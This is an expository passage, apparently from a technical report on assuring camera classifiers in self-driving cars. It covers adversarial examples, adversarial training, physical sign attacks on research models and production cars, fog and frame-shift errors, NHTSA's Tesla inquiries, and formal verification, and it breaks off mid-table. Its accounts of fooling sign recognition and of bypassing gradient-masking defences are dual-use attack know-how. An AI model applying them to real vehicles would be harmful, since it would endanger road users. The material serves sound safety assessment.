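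The fourth step has the weakest evidence for vehicles. The evidence comes mostly from photographs of everyday things and from handwritten digits, and a detector that looks for only one category might do better. But the effect has appeared in networks of many designs and in linear classifiers, so it would be reasonable to ask a manufacturer to show that its detector is an exception.

The conclusion is also limited to individual neighbouring images and does not apply to averages. If testers draw road images at random, the share that the detector gets wrong is still a fair estimate of how often it will fail on roads like those. But they do not get the extra confidence that visible boundaries give to a tester of ordinary code.

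The loss is clearest in boundary-value testing. Salay and colleagues listed it among the techniques that carry over to a trained model. A tester can run a network on any image, but boundary-value testing requires knowing which images lie near a boundary. A tester can find the boundary of SMIRK's braking rule by reading the code. For a pedestrian detector, a tester might try images of people who are half hidden or barely lit, because those are borderline cases for a human viewer, but the network's boundaries may be elsewhere. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the general point that people cannot always foresee which inputs a model will treat as meaningfully different.

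Testers could use the adversarial search to find a classifier's boundaries. In ordinary code, they would then compare each boundary with the requirement. But no requirement puts a boundary between two images that differ by one level, so every boundary the search finds between such images is an error, and it finds one near almost every image. Nearly every classifier fails this test, so to tell good classifiers from bad ones, testers have to measure how large a change each one withstands.

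Transfer also weakens redundancy. The figure of about 10⁻⁸ per hour for a double error in the taxiing system of Boniol and colleagues depends on its two parts failing independently. If the parts were two separately trained networks, each with the same error probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and an image that misled one had a 43% chance of misleading the other, the figure would be 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, thousands of times higher. The 43% comes from deliberately altered digits, so it does not estimate how often two detectors would fail together in rain, but it shows that separate training data do not make two networks independent. The same problem limits *DeepXplore*, which cannot find an error that all its networks make.

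### Whether such images are too rare to matter

An engineer could still object that nobody will meet such an image by accident. Camera noise is random, and in the linear example random noise had a chance of less than 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ of changing the label. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely improbable yet lie close to virtually every image, much as there is a fraction close to every number. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, slides from a 2014 reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, record a participant's remark that a classifier could always be wrong on such a set without affecting its average error.

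A classifier can have a very low failure rate on noisy images and still mislabel an image very close to one it labels correctly. Assume that the boundary between two labels is flat near an image, and that the camera adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value, which would look like heavy grain. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away, a total distance of 0.233. Spread over the image's 150,528 values, that is an average change of about 0.0006, or 0.15 of a brightness level. For a classifier that gets only one noisy copy in a billion wrong, the boundary is six standard deviations away, and the average change needed to reach it is still only 0.4 of a level.

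The same calculation suggests that ordinary improvements in classifiers won't eliminate these images. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical claim by Ford and colleagues that any classifier of high-dimensional inputs, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if it makes any mistakes on noisy or naturally varying inputs.

The low probability of hitting on the right 25,500 values by chance doesn't protect against an attacker who can choose the input, because the attacker can calculate them. The attacker may not even need the manufacturer's parameters, since images that fool one classifier often fool others. Changing individual pixel values does require access to the image after the camera has taken it, and someone with that much access to a car could probably do more harm in other ways. Researchers have therefore turned to altering real objects with stickers and prints, which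 is a different and harder task.

The reply also depends on the assumption that tests serve only to estimate a failure rate. Testers of ordinary software also use them to confirm what they have understood from reading the code. If a program printed the right braking time for 12 and 12.1 metres per second and nonsense for 12.05, a reviewer would conclude that the program doesn't calculate what everyone thought it did, and would want to know what else it gets wrong, even though cars rarely travel at exactly that speed. That reaction is sound for a ten-line program but too strong for a classifier, since the calculation above shows that even a very good classifier can have such a flaw. Assessors still can't treat adversarial examples as a curiosity, because the images are evidence that the classifier recognises pedestrians by some means other than the one people had in mind.

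The engineer is largely right about accidental failures but wrong about deliberate attacks. For accidental failures, an assessor should worry more about unfamiliar scenes than about chance changes to pixels.

### Training on the worst case

The most successful defence is to include adversarial examples in the training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within a permitted set of changes:

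(1/n) · Σ max L(f(xᵢ + r; θ), yᵢ), with the maximum over all permitted r

Here n is the number of training images. For each batch, the algorithm searches for the image changes that most increase the current network's error, then adjusts the parameters to help the network label the changed images correctly. It searches again each time because the changes that cause the most error differ once the parameters change.

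Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network by giving equal weight to ordinary digits and digits altered by their one-step method. This reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network was still wrong, its average confidence was 81.4%, so a confidence threshold would have caught few of these errors. Random noise was as ineffective in training as it is in testing. Networks trained with noise of the same size got 86.2% or 90.4% of the altered digits wrong, depending on the type of noise, which is close to the 89.4% error rate with no defence.

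Many other defences seemed to work but later failed. Often they had seemed to work because they obstructed the search their designers used to test them. Suppose an engineer rounds every pixel value to the nearest of sixteen shades before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. It misses the misclassified images that still exist. An attacker can get around this by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step did not exist, or by searching on another network and relying on the altered images to transfer to this one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner had already got past ten methods for detecting altered images.

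An assessor who reads that an attack on a detector failed has to ask whether the attack could have succeeded. The failure shows only that one search found no change to the image that fooled the detector. Ruling out every change within a stated set takes a mathematical proof.

### Robust accuracy today

RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers designed to resist attacks, tests every entry with the same combination of four attacks, called AutoAttack. It reports each classifier's robust accuracy, which is the share of test images it still labels correctly when the attacks may alter each image within a set limit. A better attack might find more errors, so the true robust accuracy is the same as the reported figure or lower.

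*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of these classifiers with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust classifier in each of four tests. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred categories, and the version of ImageNet used here has a thousand.

| Images and permitted change | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images | Most robust classifier, unaltered images | Most robust classifier, under attack |
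| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, up to 8 levels per value | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, total change ‖r‖ up to 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8 levels per value | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, up to 4 levels per value | 91.0% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest classifier in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, so newer ones may have beaten these figures. The figures are a large improvement on ordinary training, which leaves almost no robust accuracy, but they are still far from what an assessor would accept. Changes of at most 4 levels out of 255 can make even the best ImageNet classifier mislabel more than a third of the images.

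Making a classifier robust also usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, though by less than the table suggests, because the best ordinary classifiers often have a different architecture and some learned from far more images. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of exactly the same architecture and found average losses of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The non-robust account predicts such a loss, because adversarial training stops a network from using patterns that help it on ordinary images. The loss doesn't occur in every task, since Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly lowered the ordinary error rate on handwritten digits.

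None of these tests involved pedestrians, so the percentages don't predict how well a braking system would perform. Finding people on a road is in some ways easier than sorting photographs into a thousand categories. The tests also allowed only small changes to each pixel. A shadow across a coat can change pixels by 50 levels, and a classifier trained to withstand changes of 4 may or may not withstand that.

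A manufacturer still has to choose between accuracy on ordinary frames and resistance to attack. If adversarial training made SMIRK's detector miss one more pedestrian in a hundred on ordinary frames, its developers would be adding a danger on every drive to protect against attacks that may never happen. For a system that strangers have a reason to attack, developers could reasonably choose resistance, but they would have to estimate the likelihood of an attack in the hazard analysis, and engineers have no failure statistics for that.

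## Misclassification on the road: altered signs, weather and video frames

The searches described so far changed pixel values in an image file. A classifier in a car gets its images from a moving camera, and a change of one brightness level on a sign may vanish in shadows, lens blur or sensor noise. The laboratory finding therefore matters for driving only if classifiers make similar errors on images taken by a camera. Such errors could occur because somebody alters the scene on purpose, fog or blur degrades the picture, or the image shifts slightly between frames.

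### Photographs of altered photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed ordinary and altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone in normal indoor light, and ran an image classifier on the phone photos. The table shows how often the classifier was right. Each row comes from 102 randomly chosen images.

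| Method and largest change per value | Altered, from the file | Altered, photographed | Ordinary, photographed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step, 16 levels | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| One step, 4 levels | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% |
| Repeated search, 16 levels | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Repeated search, 4 levels | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

The one-step method is the fast gradient sign method. The repeated search makes many small changes that steer the image towards the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. It was highly effective when the classifier received the image files directly, but when pixel values could change by at most 4 levels, its effect almost disappeared after the images were printed and photographed with a phone. The fast gradient sign method was less effective on the files, but more of its effect survived printing and photographing. Kurakin and colleagues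 suggest that the repeated search produces finer changes, which depend on exact relationships between pixels that printing and photographing disturb.

They also tried images that the classifier had mislabelled with at least 80% confidence before printing. With the repeated searches, these errors persisted in photographs of the prints less often than errors in randomly chosen images did, so the classifier's confidence in a wrong label was a poor guide to whether the error would last.

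### Stickers on a stop sign

Someone who wants to make passing cars misclassify a sign cannot control the background behind it and needs an alteration that works from many distances and angles. The alteration can be visible, as long as people take it for graffiti and still read the sign correctly.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45". They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. They then filmed it with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The most effective stickers produced the false label in all the still photographs and 84.8% of the video frames. Stickers made to look like scrawled words produced it in only two-thirds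 of the stills. A second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, gave a false speed limit in 80% of the stills and misclassified the sign in 87.5% of the video frames.

These rates are high for something a vandal could quickly stick on a sign, but the researchers had built both classifiers themselves and knew every parameter. They also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With a rougher automatic crop, one classifier gave the intended false label in 70% of cases and the other in 60%, although both gave some wrong label in at least 90%. A car has to find the sign in the frame before it can classify it, and Eykholt and colleagues left that step out. Later research often has similar gaps. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for instance, tested classifiers with signs printed on A4 paper, far smaller than real ones.

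### Four production cars

Researchers have also tested whether these attacks work on cars that people can buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tried three published methods for hiding signs, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the alterations on two publicly available detectors and relied on the effects transferring to the cars.

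The researchers drove each car past altered stop signs, altered 25 mph signs, or both, depending on which the car could recognise. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have. Attacks failed on all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector, and succeeded on all three for the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

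Both successful attacks involved stop signs and worked on the same car. One used the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred between research models only 18.9% of the time. Results on research models therefore overstated the danger of the attacks for most of these cars and understated it for one.

Part of the explanation may lie outside the classifier. Wang and colleagues showed each car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Once these cars recognise a sign, they keep it in memory until they pass its location.

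Such a memory helps against attempts to hide a sign. Suppose a car has ten separate chances to recognise a stop sign, and an alteration defeats each of them with probability 0.9. If the chances are independent, the car misses the sign altogether with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

But the same memory makes it easier to convince a car that it has seen a sign where there is none. If a false pattern works on each chance with a probability of only 0.1, the car ends up remembering a sign that does not exist with probability

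1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The chances of detecting a sign in successive video frames are not independent, because the same light falls on the sign each time. Wang and colleagues prove, however, that when a system remembers the signs it has detected, hiding a sign is never easier than faking one. When they rescored earlier hiding methods to account for this memory, some success rates of 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less.

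Memory cannot fully explain the results, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the manufacturers' detectors and the research ones probably matter too, but outsiders cannot check this because the manufacturers keep their detectors secret.

The test conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. Over the last 50 metres, a camera that takes ten frames a second, as SMIRK's does, gets about 224 frames at 5 mph but only about 25 at 45 mph. A hiding attack that failed on the roof because the car detected the object in one frame in a hundred might succeed on a main road.

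A team that includes some of the same researchers has since tried the opposite attack. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made patterns that look like a logo or street art to people but that a classifier labels as a traffic sign. They report a 97% success rate on the sign recognition of two production cars, consistent with the arithmetic above. In one of their examples, a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could make a car slow down abruptly in front of other traffic.

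As of late 2026, no independent team seems to have repeated either experiment on production cars. Recent work in simulators shows that success can depend on the details of the attack. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), only the version of a road pattern that researchers had adjusted for the lighting brought the simulated car to a halt.

The two studies of production cars suggest that altered signs can mislead some of the systems on sale, but that nobody can predict which ones from experiments on research classifiers. An assessor would have to test the actual car with both false signs and hidden ones.

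### Fog, blur and snow

Fog can cause misclassification without an attacker, so the problem is one for engineers as well as the security team, even though most cars will never encounter someone with a printed pattern.

ImageNet-C, the standard test for ordinary image degradation, comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It contains ImageNet photographs altered in 15 ways, including fog, snow, frost, motion blur and pixelation, each at five severities. Researchers are supposed to test on these images without training on them, because a car will also meet kinds of degradation that its developers did not think of. ImageNet-C measures a classifier's average performance across these changes, whereas a search for adversarial examples measures its performance on the worst permitted change.

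Some kinds of damage are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compared each classifier with AlexNet, a design from 2012. For each kind of damage,

corruption error = classifier's error rates at the five severities, added up ÷ AlexNet's, added up

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" (2019) tested image classifiers on photographs damaged in 15 ways, including fog and blur. For each kind of damage, it expressed a network's error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's, then averaged the 15 results, so AlexNet scored 100 and lower scores were better. ResNet-50, which appeared three years after AlexNet, scored 76.7. Its error rate on undamaged photographs was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a fall of 45%, but on damaged ones the average fall was only about 23%. It did better with changed brightness (57) and fog (66) than with the blur of frosted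 glass (89). Much of the progress made on ordinary test photographs in those years did not carry over to damaged ones.

Newer classifiers score better, so these numbers don't show how well a current car can see in fog. The test also has limits that can bias its results in different directions. An algorithm adds fog to a flat photograph without accounting for distance, whereas real fog hides a pedestrian at 80 metres much more than one at 20. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a criticism that such tests often make classifiers look less robust than they are. The tests give a classifier no chance to adapt to the damaged images, but a car that drives into fog usually stays in it for a while, and its software could adapt.

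An assessor might hope that a classifier with a good score for fog would also do well on other measures. A study of more than 500 models gives little support for that. A Stanford laboratory carried it out with funding from CSET. The researchers used three tasks: recognising animal species, finding cancer in medical images and classifying land use from satellite images. They measured five things:

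- accuracy on images like those used in training
- accuracy on somewhat different images, such as those from another hospital's scanner
- ability to flag images unlike anything in training
- whether stated confidence matches how often the model is right
- resistance to adversarial examples

They then tried many changes to the data, architecture and training method. Almost every change improved only one of the five measures. For example, training on slightly edited copies of the images helped the model handle somewhat different images, but did not clearly improve its confidence estimates or its detection of unfamiliar images. The exception was pre-training, in which a model first learns a loosely related task from a large general collection of images. This slightly lowered accuracy on familiar images but improved the other measures.

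None of the three tasks involved driving, but the lesson probably carries over. A manufacturer's good results in simulated snow show very little about how its system handles sun glare. CSET also warns that laboratory tests do not measure real-world performance, which might not improve even when the measured qualities do.

### One pixel to the side

People would forgive some errors in fog because it visibly degrades the image. Errors that follow a change nobody can see are harder to excuse, and they occur even when no one has searched for changes that cause them.

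Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel each. When they cropped the photographs in the usual way, the shift changed the classifier's top label for roughly 5% to 14% of the images, depending on the network. When they shrank each photograph and placed it on a larger black background, the shift changed the top label for up to 30%.

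This is surprising because these networks apply the same small filters at every position in the image. If a wheel moves one pixel to the right, the response to it should move too and the final label should stay the same. But to save computation, most networks keep the responses at only some positions. Suppose a unit responds only when a wheel is exactly centred under it, and the next layer keeps only the even columns. If the wheel moves one pixel from an even column to an odd one, its response is dropped, just as the signpost vanished in the resizing example. In one of the networks, the layers together skip by a factor of 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 60², or 3,600, is certain to leave the label unchanged.

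Smoothing the network's responses before discarding some of them reduces the problem, and so does training on more shifted copies of the photographs. Azulay and Weiss found that neither remedy fully solved it, and that training on shifted copies made the networks stable mainly for images that resembled the training photographs.

The 30% figure is surely too pessimistic for a pedestrian detector. The black border was unusual for these networks, and with a thousand possible labels, a change may only be from one breed of dog to another. On average, the shift changed the network's confidence in its original label by 3 to 9 percentage points, so in many of the images whose label changed, the top two labels probably had similar scores before the shift.

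Video provides more realistic changes. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, collected 3,139 groups of video frames, each with one main frame and up to ten frames on either side, about a third of a second each way. Four people removed any frames that looked noticeably different from the main one. The researchers first measured accuracy on the main frames. Then they counted a group as correct only if the classifier got every frame in it right.

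| Network and video collection | Main frame | Worst frame in the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier, ImageNet-Vid | 84.8% | 70.2% |
| Classifier, YouTube-BB | 92.9% | 84.7% |
| Detector, ImageNet-Vid (mean average precision) | 62.8 | 48.8 |

The table shows the best classifier tested. Across all the classifiers, the median drop was 16 percentage points on one collection and 10 on the other. The three detectors, which draw boxes around objects as well as naming them, had a median drop of 14 points on their own scale. One detector recognised a fox in the main frame but labelled it a sheep in a neighbouring one.

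Defences against other kinds of change did not help much. Training with added noise or blur left the gap between accuracy on the main frames and accuracy on the worst frames about as wide as before. On the first collection, an adversarially trained network classified 54.3% of the main frames correctly, and 40.8% when the worst frame was counted. An ordinary network without special training on video classified 52.5% of the worst frames correctly.

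These networks are at least seven years old, and current detectors are more accurate. Shankar and colleagues found that classifiers that did better on the main frames also did better on the worst ones, so part of the improvement should carry over to the worst frames. But even their best classifiers were less accurate on the worst frames than on the main ones, and a manufacturer today would have to measure that gap on its own detector.

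Most drives involve no attacker, so altered signs are not a concern on those drives. The video errors still are, because nobody searched for frames that would cause them. Testers can estimate how often such natural errors will occur by counting them on test drives, provided the roads and weather are similar to those the vehicle will encounter later. But even years of test driving might not reveal a pattern that an attacker designs later.

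### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

Evidence from cars in use is harder to interpret, because a crash report rarely shows what the classifier did. NHTSA's largest inquiry into camera perception concerns Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), which mostly requires a driver to supervise it. Tesla stopped fitting radar to some models in 2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Software is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

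NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By then the agency had identified nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

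In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that Tesla's FSD either failed to detect that its cameras were impaired or gave no warning until just before impact. It also found that FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, as Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports. Tesla has updated the warning software since the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. The agency suspects there were more crashes, because limits in Tesla's data made it hard to identify them all.

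On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. One request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", according to the Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji, citing Electrek. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. No outcome was public at that point.

The agency found that warnings failed but did not establish why the system missed the vehicles. Low sun may have washed out the image too completely for any classifier to detect a vehicle, or the vehicle may have been faint but visible and the network missed it. Better training could help only in the second case. In Uber's Tempe crash, investigators could separate faulty labels from faulty design because they had a record of every label the system assigned in the last seconds before impact.

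The same difficulty arises in two other NHTSA files. In October 2025 the agency began examining 2.88 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations under FSD, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Xinhua's report, *US to investigate nearly 2.9 million "Full Self-Driving" Teslas*, mentions owners' complaints that the system misread traffic lights, but also cars that changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reported that the agency was reviewing a petition about some 1,000 driverless taxis. A car may speed past a school because it missed the sign, because its map lacks the zone, or because its planning software ignored a limit that the classifier had read correctly.

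### What tracking and a second sensor can absorb

Few systems act on a single frame. The simulated car in *AdROD* (2026), for example, begins to stop for a stop sign only after detecting it in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. A rule like this keeps the car from stopping for an occasional false detection. Tracking can also estimate a pedestrian's position in a frame where the detector misses her.

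Tracking objects across frames compensates well for misclassification only if the errors are scattered. The best classifier on the YouTube videos got 92.9% of the main frames right. If its errors had been independent from frame to frame, it would have got every frame right in less than a quarter of the groups of about twenty frames. It did so in 84.7% of them. The errors must therefore have been concentrated in certain scenes, where the classifier was wrong repeatedly, and tracking can do little when the classifier misses a pedestrian in most of the frames.

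SMIRK's targets are a miss rate of at most 7% in single frames and no more than one missed frame in 99% of five-frame runs. A detector that missed 7% of frames independently would miss two or more in about 4% of runs, above the 1% allowed. A detector whose misses always came together would miss all five frames in 7% of runs, but its single-frame test score would be the same.

Waiting for confirmation also takes time. At ten frames a second and 70 km/h, a car travels about four metres between the first frame and the third. The defence proposed in *AdROD* had a related problem at high speed, when too few frames contained the sign for its tracking to start.

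Other sensors can help with failures that last. Glare that blinds a camera has no effect on radar. Some developers, including Waymo, also use laser sensors, according to the TAG24 article *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe*. But the benefit depends on how engineers combine the sensors. Suppose a camera misses 7% of pedestrians and a radar misses 1%, independently of each other. If either sensor alone can trigger the brakes, the car misses 0.07 × 0.01, or 0.07%. If both must detect the pedestrian, it misses 1 − 0.93 × 0.99, or nearly 8%, which is worse than the camera alone.

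SMIRK brakes only when the radar and camera agree. This protects against braking for a drinks can, but in fog the camera could miss a pedestrian the radar had detected, and the car would drive on. Braking on radar alone would bring back the false alarms.

Neither arrangement helps with a misread speed limit, because radar cannot read signs. A stored map could supply the correct limit, unless a temporary roadworks sign has changed it.

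## What a mathematical proof about a classifier covers

A proof covers every image in a stated set at once, so it can rule out failures on images in that set that nobody has tried. Road tests and attacks can't do this because they try one image at a time. A proof doesn't require anyone to understand the network. A program works through the arithmetic of the layers and tries to show that every image in the set gets the same label.

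The usual question concerns one image x and a limit ε on how far each pixel value may move:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, is f(x′) = f(x)?

If the answer is yes, the network has a proved bound of ε at x. Researchers often call this a certificate, but it is unrelated to an authority's certification of a vehicle.

Tools answer the question mainly with exact or approximate methods. An exact method always finds the answer, given enough time. An approximate method calculates a range that contains every possible output but may also contain impossible ones. If the label is the same across the whole range, that proves the bound. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the label may change only for impossible outputs.

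### Both methods on a network with two units

Take a network with two inputs that answers "pedestrian" when its score is above zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

score = h₂ − h₁

For inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, h₁ is 0.1, h₂ is 0.4 and the score is 0.3. If each input can move by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The question is whether the score can fall to zero within those ranges.

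Interval arithmetic, the simplest approximate method, calculates lower and upper bounds for the value at each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.3. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and so does h₂. The score is therefore at least 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Because this bound is below zero, the method cannot rule out a negative score.

The bound is too low because it combines two situations that cannot occur together, since h₂ is 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.4 and h₁ is 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.6.

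An exact method can avoid this by splitting the problem into cases. The input to h₂ is always positive, so h₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Only h₁ can be either active or inactive.

- If h₁ is active, the score is (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ − 0.5. Since x₂ is at least 0.3, the score is at least 0.1.
- If h₁ is off, the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. In this case x₂ is at least as large as x₁, so both are at least 0.4 and the score is at least 0.3.

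The true minimum is 0.1, and the label cannot change.

Better approximations come close to this without splitting. One of them replaces the bent ReLU function with a straight line that lies on or above it. Over the range from −0.1 to 0.3, that line gives h₁ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075. Substituting it into the score gives

score ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.575

which is lowest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.05. This is half the true minimum but still above zero, so it proves the bound.

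| Method | Guaranteed score for changes of 0.1 | Proves the label for changes below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | −0.1 | 0.075 |
| Straight-line bound | 0.05 | about 0.117 |
| Splitting into cases | 0.1 | 0.15 |

### Three hundred units and an approaching aircraft

The example needed two cases because one unit could be on or off. Two such units would need up to four cases, and n units up to 2ⁿ. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

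Many real cases are easier than the worst case. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' exact method, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases, on and off, only after repairing it five times. Often, once the program had split about a tenth of the units, the rest were fixed as either on or off.

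"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" reports tests on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. The networks replaced a table of more than two gigabytes with less than three megabytes of parameters. Each network's five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for advisories such as "strong right" and "clear of conflict". Each network has 300 ReLU units, which can each be active or inactive, so checking every combination separately could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰.

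Testers had already run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not cover every situation in between. Reluplex proved that, under the stated conditions, 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. For 41 networks, it also proved a property of the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Those 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four networks.

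One requirement stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. The behaviour was acceptable, however, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, which may have been a turn. The search had shown that the requirement was too strict, a kind of mistake that a good code review sometimes finds.

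A proof can cover a whole class of real situations when each input to the classifier is a meaningful quantity, such as a distance or an angle. An engineer can then define "near and approaching from the left" as a range of distances and angles, and the proof holds for every encounter in that range. The inputs to a vision system are pixel values, and nobody can define "pedestrian" as a range of those, so proofs about vision usually start from a photograph and cover images whose pixel values differ slightly from it.

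### Proofs by adding noise

Exact methods could not handle large image classifiers when *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analysed an alternative, randomised smoothing. This method leaves the network f unchanged and builds a new classifier g on top of it. To label an image, g adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs f on each and returns the most common label.

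Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ, f gives the most common label with probability p_A, and no other label has a probability above p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g keeps its label for every change with a total size ‖r‖ below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

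With two labels, if a tenth of the noisy copies cross a flat boundary, the earlier calculation for camera noise gives the same distance to that boundary. Moving the image that far toward the boundary would put half of the copies on the wrong side. A real boundary can have any shape, but Cohen and colleagues showed that a flat one is the worst case. The proof therefore requires no information about the inside of the network and works for networks of any size.

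A radius of 0.64 is small for an image with 150,528 values. Spread evenly across them, it allows each value to change by about 0.0017, or 0.42 of a brightness level. If the whole photograph becomes one level brighter, the total change is 1.52 and the proof no longer applies. In the 2019 experiments, the best smoothed classifiers were correct with a proved radius of 1 for 37% of the ImageNet photographs tested, and with a radius of 2 for 19%.

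Stronger noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Ordinary ResNet-50 networks label about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Smoothed classifiers built on that design labelled 67% correctly with noise of 0.25 and 57% with noise of 0.5.

The probabilities also have to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph to establish its radius. This took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card and left a chance of up to 0.1% that the stated radius was wrong. Just labelling an image takes fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but g gave no answer for 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close. SMIRK's camera delivers a frame every 0.1 seconds. Newer hardware would keep up with the camera, but the developers would still have to decide what the car does when the classifier gives no answer.

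The guarantee applies only to g. If a manufacturer proves a radius this way and then installs f alone to save time, the proof does not cover the classifier in the car.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

Researchers compare their tools every year in the VNN-COMP competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that 13 tools took part, up from the seven ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). α,β-CROWN won both years. It combines straight-line bounds with splitting, which it uses only where the bounds are too loose.

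Verifying the collision-avoidance networks is now routine, with a time limit of 116 seconds per problem. The vision problems are closer to what a car needs.

| Network | Input values | What a tool has to prove | Problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
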